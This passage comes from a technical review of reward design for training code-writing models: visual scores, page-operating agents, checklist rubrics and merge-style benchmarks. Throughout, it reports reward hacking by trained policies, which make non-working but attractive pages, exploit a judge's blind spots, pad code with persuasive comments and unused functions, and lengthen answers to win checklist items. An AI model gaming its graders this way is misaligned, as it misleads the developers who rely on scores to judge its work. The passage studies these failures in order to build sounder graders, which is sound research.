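After training on the visual reward alone, Qwen2.5-7B passed slightly fewer unit tests for simple pages (63.25%, down from 65%), although its pages looked better. Llama 3.1 8B passed more (61.75%, up from 57.5%). Evidently, training on the visual reward can make pages work less well, but it doesn't always.

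For charts, the grader can compare the rendered picture with a target, but a crude comparison is easy to satisfy because a chart with one wrong bar is almost the same picture as the correct chart. *Visual-ERM* (2026) tested two scores, one comparing text and the other comparing general image features. Both gave nearly perfect marks to outputs that were visibly wrong. When the researchers trained a chart-writing policy against each score, the scores rose quickly and levelled off, but the charts did not improve. The researchers consider this consistent with reward hacking. Training with a reward model that had learned to notice small differences led to continued improvement.

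### Letting an agent operate the page

A grader that clicks the button can tell the dead page from the working one. Tsai, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *WebUIProof*, built a benchmark of 219 tasks on this principle, with about 3,000 tests. An agent looks at the page, chooses an action such as a click or some typing, observes the result, and finally rates the test as fully, partly or not passed. The researchers also used an agent of this kind as part of a training reward:

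$$R = 0.6\,v + 0.3\,u + 0.1\,m$$

Here v is a visual score from screenshots, u is the share of the agent's actions that succeed, and m comes from an automatic analysis of the code. The analysis gives bonuses for features such as a richer component structure, so program B's style might earn a little extra even here. Small penalties also apply, for example for invalid outputs.

When Tsai and colleagues trained on interaction tests alone, the model produced pages that worked but were minimal. Training on visual scores alone produced attractive pages that behaved poorly, and combining the two gave the most balanced results. Shifting weight from the visual score to the interaction tests raised the share of pages on which every action succeeded from about 28% to 37%, and the share that built successfully from about 58% to 64%. The visual score was highest, at about 0.70 out of 1, when its weight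 was 0.8.

The way the training agent chooses its tests could explain the minimal pages. It proposes actions for the controls it sees on the finished page, so it may never test a feature that the policy left out. A page with one working button scores 100%, while a page where eight of ten buttons work scores 80%.

The main benchmark results show how much the interaction reward added to the visual one. The table gives these results for Qwen2.5-14B on the 149 ordinary web tasks. A partly passed test counts as half a pass, and a page that doesn't build fails all its tests.

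| Training | Failed to build (%) | Function tests (%) | Design tests (%) | All tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 56.3 | 26.0 | 24.1 | 26.1 |
| Visual reward | 41.4 | 39.9 | 50.0 | 38.8 |
| Combined reward | 36.1 | 44.3 | 46.3 | 41.8 |

The visual reward alone produced most of the improvement, even on tests of function, although its pages were described as poorly behaved. The combined reward added another 3 points overall because more pages built. Among the pages that built, the score was about 66% with the visual reward and 65% with the combined one. For a second model, MiMo-7B, it was about 56% with both. The interaction reward was therefore useful, but these figures don't show that it made finished pages work better.

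Weaknesses in the reward may help explain this. The training agent can count an action as successful if it causes an observable change, so a button that only changes its own label could pass. The visual judge gives up to half of its basic marks for visible controls, with more marks for more controls, whether or not they work. The interaction score should penalize controls that don't work, but its weight is only 0.3, compared with 0.6 for the visual score. A page with a visual score of 0.9 and no working controls earns 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 from the two scores. A plain page with a visual score of 0.4 on which everything works earns the same total (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.54).

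### Unreliable agents and slow training

An operating agent also makes mistakes. Tsai and colleagues compared the benchmark agent's verdicts with human verdicts on 100 samples from each of three models, and the two agreed on 82 to 86 samples per model. Most disagreements involved a partial pass, but one side gave a full pass and the other a fail once for Claude Sonnet 4, three times for Gemini 2.5 Pro and five times for the policy trained with the combined reward. This pattern could arise if the policy had learned to exploit the agent's blind spots during training, although the numbers are too small to rule out chance.

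Raising the agent's limit from 5 to 15 steps increased its agreement with people from 80% to 87% and eliminated timeouts, but the share of cases in which it couldn't find the right control rose from 3% to 9%. Random mistakes like these make training slower and noisier, but consistent mistakes are worse because a policy can learn from them. If the agent always overlooks small icons, for instance, a policy will learn to avoid icons even when they work.

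Training with the agent took 15 to 30 minutes per step on four GPUs, for batches of 24 tasks with three attempts each, so a run of 100 steps lasted one to two days. Training with screenshots can also take a lot of compute. ReLook needed 80 minutes per step on 64 GPUs, half of which ran the judge, although its batches were far larger (256 tasks with eight attempts each) and the policy could revise each page several times.

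### When looks are part of the job

A developer can delete the comments from ordinary code before a judge reads it. Deleting the colours and layout from a web page would remove part of what the user asked for. A grader that ignores appearance fails to measure part of the task, and a policy can exploit that omission too.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to write browser games. An agent played each game for up to eight turns, and a judge scored the result. The model learned to simplify the visuals and drop features while keeping a few interactions that were easy to verify. On a separate games benchmark, its functionality score rose from 56.1 to 60.5 out of 100, but its score for looks fell from 81.5 to 71.3. The judge saw screenshots and had instructions to assess them, but it tended to overlook worse visuals when a page worked better. A developer who tested only on WebGen-Bench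 would have missed the problem, because the score there rose from 48.8% to 52.2%.

To fix this, they compared each game with a version that GPT-5.5 had written in advance. A second judge compares the best screenshot of each and subtracts points if the new game looks clearly worse. A game that looks at least as good as the reference loses nothing, so the policy can't raise its score by decorating the game further. With this penalty, the appearance score recovered to 82.3, while the functionality score slipped from 60.5 to 58.2, still above where it started. Using screenshots from the original model as references worked almost as well at first, but several scores fell later in training.

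Wang and colleagues also recorded which functions ran during each successful action and used this to weight the advantage across the code, rather than giving every token the same advantage. In a good game, code that directly handled a successful click gets a weight of 1.5 and code that no successful action used gets 1, before a final rescaling. In a bad game, where the advantage is negative, the weights are 0.5 and 1, so training discourages the unused code more strongly. This should discourage functions that nothing calls, though the researchers didn't measure padding. With this change, the score for functionality reached 63.2 and the score for looks reached 87.5.

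Jiang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *WebVibe*, avoided the operating agent by preparing the checks in advance. They first generated a working reference site for each task and confirmed in a browser that its links and controls behaved as planned. During training, a script performs the same actions on the policy's site. For a filter, the right items must appear and the others must disappear, so a button that only highlights itself fails. The reward is

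$$R = g\,(0.5\,F + 0.5\,V)$$

where g is 0 if the site is incomplete or doesn't render and 1 otherwise, F is the share of checks passed, and V is the average visual similarity to the reference site before and after the actions. If the policy's site never reaches one of these states, its visual score for that state is 0.

In the earlier example, this reward easily separates the two attractive pages. Suppose there is one check and two states, before and after the click, and each page has a similarity of 0.9 to the reference in every state it reaches. The working page gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. The dead page fails the check and never shows an answer, so its V is 0.45 and its reward is about 0.23. Even a plain working page with a similarity of 0.6 gets 0.80.

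Training a 9-billion-parameter model with GRPO on this reward raised its functional score from 34.3 to 43.4 and its visual score from 21.2 to 36.2 on Vision2Web, a benchmark in which an agent tests the sites. Part of this gain came from the model finishing more sites. Before training, it had often repeated itself until it ran out of space, and the reward gives such outputs 0.

The checks can also be too strict because they find controls by their visible labels. In one published example, a check failed because the script couldn't find the policy's search box by its label. A site with a working search under a different label could lose reward this way, just as some correct bug fixes failed SWE-bench tests because they used an unexpected function name. The method also needs a reference site for every task, and the researchers built more than 31,000. A user who just asks for a WhatsApp clone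 hasn't specified any labels or layout, so a developer still needs a grader that can judge the page without a reference.

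## Checklists that split one score into many checks

A request for a WhatsApp clone comes without a reference site, but a developer can still list what a good answer should have, such as a box for typing a message and a button that sends it. A checklist, also called a rubric, is a list of separate yes-or-no criteria whose results the grader combines into one score. If item k has weight w_k, and s_k is 1 when the output meets the item and 0 when it doesn't, the score is usually

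$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

A program that meets items with weights 3 and 1 but misses one with weight 2 scores 4/6, or about 0.67.

The grader can check some items by running the program, such as "returns 3 for [5, 5, 3]", but can check others, such as "has clear variable names", only by reading it. Developers can often write the same requirement either way. If the item is "handles repeated numbers" and a judge reads the code, program B has a good chance of passing because of its padding. If the item gives the expected result for [5, 5, 3] and the grader runs the code, B fails. A checklist that the grader checks only by reading is still execution-free grading, but with narrower questions.

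### A ten-item illustration

As an illustration, suppose a program meets 4 of 10 equally weighted items. A judge that reads the code correctly passes those four, but it also wrongly passes 20% of the other six. The expected score is

$$\text{expected score} = m + f \times u$$

where m is the number of items the program meets, u is the number of unmet items that the judge decides by reading, and f is the share of those that it wrongly passes. The table shows what happens if persuasive comments raise f from 20% to 50%.

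| How the grader decides the six unmet items | Plain program | With persuasive comments |
|---|---|---|
| All six by reading | 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 5.2 | 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 7.0 |
| Five by reliable execution, one by reading | 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 | 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 |

The comments add 1.8 points when the judge grades every item by reading, and 0.3 when running the code decides five of the unmet items. Splitting the score into ten parts doesn't protect against this by itself. More items average out a judge's random mistakes, but a single comment saying that the code handles every edge case can sway several items in the same direction.

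Even the 0.3 points can matter in training, because GRPO can magnify small differences in score between programs that meet the same items.

### Checklists written from the repository

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, used checklists to choose among attempted bug fixes on SWE-bench Verified. Their method has three steps:

1. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores the repository as it was before the fix. It can read the code and run commands, but it has no access to the official fix or the hidden tests.
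2. The agent writes a checklist, usually of about 20 items. They cover the size and location of the edits, the requirements in the bug report, cheating and side effects (such as weakened tests), and the expected behaviour at run time. Each item has a weight of 1, 2 or 3.
3. GPT-5 reads the bug report, the checklist and a patch, and answers yes or no to each item. The score is the weighted share of items met.

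Nobody runs the patch, so the judge checks even the items about run-time behaviour by reading it. Raghavendra and colleagues hide the coding agent's thoughts and summaries from the judge as a precaution, because of Jain and colleagues' results.

They compared this method with several others on 16 attempts per problem from each of two models. The table shows the percentage of problems where the chosen patch passed the official tests.

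| Method of choosing a patch | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6 | 39.6 |
| Patch most similar to the other attempts | 33.2 | 47.6 |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6 | 49.0 |
| Similarity to an agent's own fix | 35.0 | 49.6 |
| Judge's overall score for the patch | 37.1 | 50.2 |
| Checklist | 40.6 | 54.2 |
| Perfect choice | 51.4 | 65.6 |

The checklist beat the best alternative by 3.5 points with one model and 4.0 with the other. Each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so some of the lead could be luck, but it appeared with both models. The checklist cost $0.29 per problem, compared with $0.52 for agent-written tests. A language model wrote those tests, so the result doesn't show that checklists beat good tests. Combining the checklist with the tests worked better than using either alone.

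Exploring the repository made the items more specific. With access to the code, the model named the class and method that the patch should add, whereas without access it wrote items such as one about targeting the right "code paths" in a parser. Patches chosen using checklists written without access were worse, by 4.0 points for one model and 1.4 for the other. Specific items are also easier to grade consistently. When GPT-5 graded a sample of Sonnet's items five times, it gave the same answer all five times on 98% of them.

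However, a good fix will fail a checklist item that names a different method to add. The official human fixes averaged only 0.82 on Sonnet's checklists, losing points most noticeably on items about where to edit. Raghavendra and colleagues also had GPT-5 classify the items failed by patches that passed the official tests but scored below 0.7. It classified 54% of these items as real concerns, such as a missed root cause, and 46% as unhelpful, often because they required one particular solution.

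One of the real concerns involved Matplotlib, a plotting library that crashed when saving certain figures with a small chart inset in a larger one. The patch avoided the crash by reporting the inset's size as zero. It passed the official tests, but the inset would be in the wrong place in the saved figure. The checklist had an item about preserving the inset's position, which the tests didn't check.

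Wrong patches typically scored around 0.4 to 0.5. This partial credit helps when ranking finished attempts, but in training it could reinforce a broken patch whenever the other attempts in its group scored lower. Raghavendra and colleagues haven't used the checklists as a training reward, and they name reward hacking as one of the problems to solve first.

Writing a checklist before scoring doesn't always help much. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to score a coding agent's next action. One agent fixed 76.9% of bugs when the model only gave a score and 77.2% when the model wrote a checklist first. Another agent fixed 73.2% and 74.3%, respectively. The margins of error were up to about a point.

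### Items drawn from recorded runs

*OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures whether coding agents follow instructions from many sources, including the user, the project's rule files, and reminders that the coding tool inserts without showing the user. Its checklists come from recordings of an agent at work. A recording shows which of these instructions reached the model.

An agent based on GPT-5.1 made 16 attempts at each of 217 tasks. GPT-5.1 then extracted yes-or-no items from the recording of each attempt and merged them into one list per task, which people and models reviewed. This produced 7,098 items, about 33 per task. In a human audit, more than 95% of the sampled items were clear, based on evidence and answerable with yes or no. The lists could still favour GPT-5.1's way of working because the items came from its own runs.

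Three judges read the full record of each new attempt, including the commands and their output, and the benchmark averages their verdicts. The eight models tested passed 80% to 86% of items, but they passed every item on only 10% to 28% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on both measures. Much of the difference between the two measures comes from requiring an agent to pass every item. An agent with an independent 86% chance of passing each of 33 items would pass them all less than 1% of the time. Ding and colleagues instead see the difference as a sign that agents are fragile on long tasks.

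An average over items can also hide a serious failure. In OctoBench, 79% of the items check whether the agent followed formats, styles and policies, and 12.5% check whether it wrote the required code. If a checklist had those proportions and weighted every item equally, an agent could follow every rule, write no working code, and still score nearly 80%. That score might be reasonable in a benchmark about following instructions, but it would be a poor reward for training a model to program.

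### Separate scores for code and picture

*PrismaCoder* (Sun, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used checklists as a training reward for models that write code for charts, web pages and drawings. For each task, a language model writes two checklists. A judge checks the source code against one and a picture of the result against the other. Code that fails to run or displays nothing gets 0. Otherwise the reward is a weighted average of the two scores, with equal weights for charts and slightly more weight on the picture for most web pages.

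One example shows why they score code and appearance separately. A page had the right text, colours and layout rules in its code, but the footer appeared in the middle of the page and covered part of a button. The page passed all five code items, for a score of 1.0, but only one of the five visual items, for a score of 0.18. A judge that gave one overall score identified the misplaced footer but awarded 78 out of 100, a higher score than about four fifths of the other samples received.

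In an experiment on Python plotting, scoring with checklists instead of asking the judge for a score directly raised the result on ChartMimic, a benchmark for reproducing charts from images, by 6.91 points. This is encouraging but covers only one kind of program. Sun and colleagues couldn't run a full comparison of training runs because each run needs about 808,000 judgments. Scoring the code and the picture separately also takes twice as many calls to the judge as scoring the picture alone, so the checklist format may not account for the whole gain.

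The lists also missed some errors. Sun and colleagues found that, in tasks that reproduce an existing page or drawing, the judge could see some mismatches only by comparing the whole result with the original, so they added an overall score back into the reward for these tasks. With their weights for reproducing pages (0.2 for code, 0.5 for visual items and 0.3 for the overall score), the page with the misplaced footer would get about 0.52.

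### Judges that credit unmet items

The most detailed study of how policies exploit checklists uses questions from medicine and science rather than code. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer these questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge in some runs and the stronger gpt-oss-120b in others. Three newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the same answers against the same checklists, but their scores did not affect the reward.

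Every 25 steps, the researchers took the items that the training judge had just started to credit and measured what share of them, by weight, all three newer models rejected.

| Training judge | Field | Early in training (%) | Late in training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 39 | 65 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 63 | 75 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Medicine | 15–21 | No upward trend |
| gpt-oss-120b | Science | 19–28 | No upward trend |

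With the weaker judge, most of the apparent progress late in training was false. The false share grew by a similar amount when Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters on the medical questions. The problem was much smaller with the stronger judge, but that judge still gave credit for many checklist items that the answers didn't meet. The judges' ordinary mistakes were enough to cause reward hacking in this study, whereas Wang and colleagues produced it in CHERRL by planting biases in a checklist judge.

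The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. In 36% of cases, an item had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that covered only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weaker judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but they were divided among the three groups in nearly the same proportions.

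A judge could make the same mistakes with code. If an item requires a program to remove duplicates and to return None for short lists, the judge might accept a program that does only one of these. It might also credit B with removing duplicates because of an unused function, or with handling edge cases because a comment mentions them. Developers can avoid the first mistake by giving each item a single requirement, and running the code can reveal all three.

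Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning signal that needs no extra judge. The policy writes answers with the checklist in its prompt, and the researchers measure how probable the same policy finds those answers with and without the checklist:

$$\text{gap} = \text{average log-probability without the checklist} - \text{average log-probability with it}$$

The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write such answers unprompted. With the weaker judge, the gap stopped closing partway through training, at about the time the newer models' scores peaked, while the training judge's score kept rising. A developer could therefore use the gap to decide when to stop training. But it measures progress towards answers that fit the checklist, so it can't show that the checklist is poor.

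### Why checklists can reward length

A judge can apply a checklist correctly and still prefer the worse answer. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the three newer models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the checklists, but preferred the original policy's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness had improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

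The size of this reversal depends partly on the instructions for judging without a checklist, which included a separate rating for conciseness and told the judges to rank a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. But when the researchers extracted and counted incorrect claims, they also found more of them in the trained policy's answers, so the decline wasn't just a matter of taste.

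Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause is the mix of items in the checklists. Items that require something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, and items about errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of items met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. With the stronger judge, answers became 2.8 times as long in medicine and 1.6 times as long in science. With the weaker judge, they became 4.1 and 2.4 times as long. The evidence for this cause is only correlational, because the researchers didn't vary the mix of items.

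A checklist can encourage longer answers, because added material may satisfy another item that checks for a feature and rarely causes such an item to fail. A yes-or-no item against unnecessary material limits the penalty for bloat, because an answer that has already failed it loses nothing more by getting longer. If nine items reward features and one rewards brevity, each worth one point, a policy that adds three features but fails the brevity item still gains two points overall.

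The following checklist for the second-largest-number task is an invented example of how this could affect code.

| Item | How the grader settles it | Program B | Program C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns 3 for [5, 5, 3] | Running | No | Yes |
| Returns None for [7] | Running | No | Yes |
| Explains what each function does | Reading | Yes | No |
| Has descriptive variable names | Reading | Yes | No |
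| Includes a function that checks the input | Reading | Yes | No |
| Divides the work into helper functions | Reading | Yes | No |

If all six items have equal weight, B scores 4/6 and C, the only program that works, scores 2/6. The judge has applied the checklist correctly, since B literally meets the four items checked by reading the code. Even perfectly reliable execution wouldn't prevent this result, because the items that require running the code have too little weight.

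### Items and limits against bloat

Checklists can include negative items, which describe something undesirable and give credit when it is absent. For code, these might cover functions that nothing calls, copied blocks or edits to unrelated files. Raghavendra and colleagues include many such items, and some patches that passed the official tests still lost points for changing too much.

However, negative items can reward a patch that does nothing. The published checklist for the Matplotlib crash has 22 items, and a patch that changed no code would satisfy about ten of them, including those about leaving the constructor and the existing tests alone. Wrong patches often did well on such items. Developers also can't list every way to write bad code, though they can usually list the features they want.

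A script can enforce some size limits without a judge. It can count the changed lines or check that every new function has a caller, and B would fail the second check. But a fixed line limit has the same weaknesses as other length penalties, so it should scale with the task, as the one in RefineSVG does.

Developers can also change the checklist itself. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair defective items before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of items at each training step, so the list keeps changing. This could make it harder for the policy to exploit a few badly judged items. It seems less likely to prevent bloat, because a random selection from a list that mostly rewards features will also mostly reward features.

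### Would a maintainer merge it?

A maintainer, who decides which changes enter a software project, can reject a patch for one serious fault no matter how much else it does well. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from the company that makes the coding agent Devin, scores patches in a similar way:

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the patch fails any blocking item} \\ \dfrac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

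If the two items in the invented checklist that require a run were blocking, B would get 0 and C would keep its 2/6. Comments and helper functions could then no longer make up for a wrong result. But blocking items need reliable evidence, which neither a judge that only reads the code nor a weak set of tests provides.

According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the original tasks for projects they maintain. The grading criteria include correctness, the quality of the patch's own tests, style, and scope discipline (leaving unrelated code alone). Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an outside description of a later version, says the grading combines hidden tests with a checklist written by the maintainers.

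Version 2.0, from October 2026, puts more emphasis on thoroughness. Its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average than those of version 1.1. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on the new version, down from 54.6%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%, down from 53.3%. Other models' scores fell further, including Gemini 4 Argon's, from 47.5% to 26.3%. These drops reflect both larger tasks and stricter criteria.

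Thoroughness can conflict with restraint, because a patch that handles more cases usually needs more code. Maintainers can set the balance for their own projects, while a general rule about length treats every project the same. But a grade for one patch is weak evidence of how code will hold up when an agent extends its own work many times. SlopCodeBench found that code steadily deteriorated under those conditions.

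FrontierCode is a benchmark, and its scoring rule would be harder to use as a training reward. On difficult tasks, every attempt in a group might fail a blocking item and score 0, as with the binary test reward. The maintainers also spent more than 40 hours on each task. Sun and colleagues used about 15,000 tasks for reinforcement learning, and preparing that many to the same standard would take about 600,000 hours, or 300 years of full-time work. By contrast, a language model can write a checklist for a web page for about one cent.
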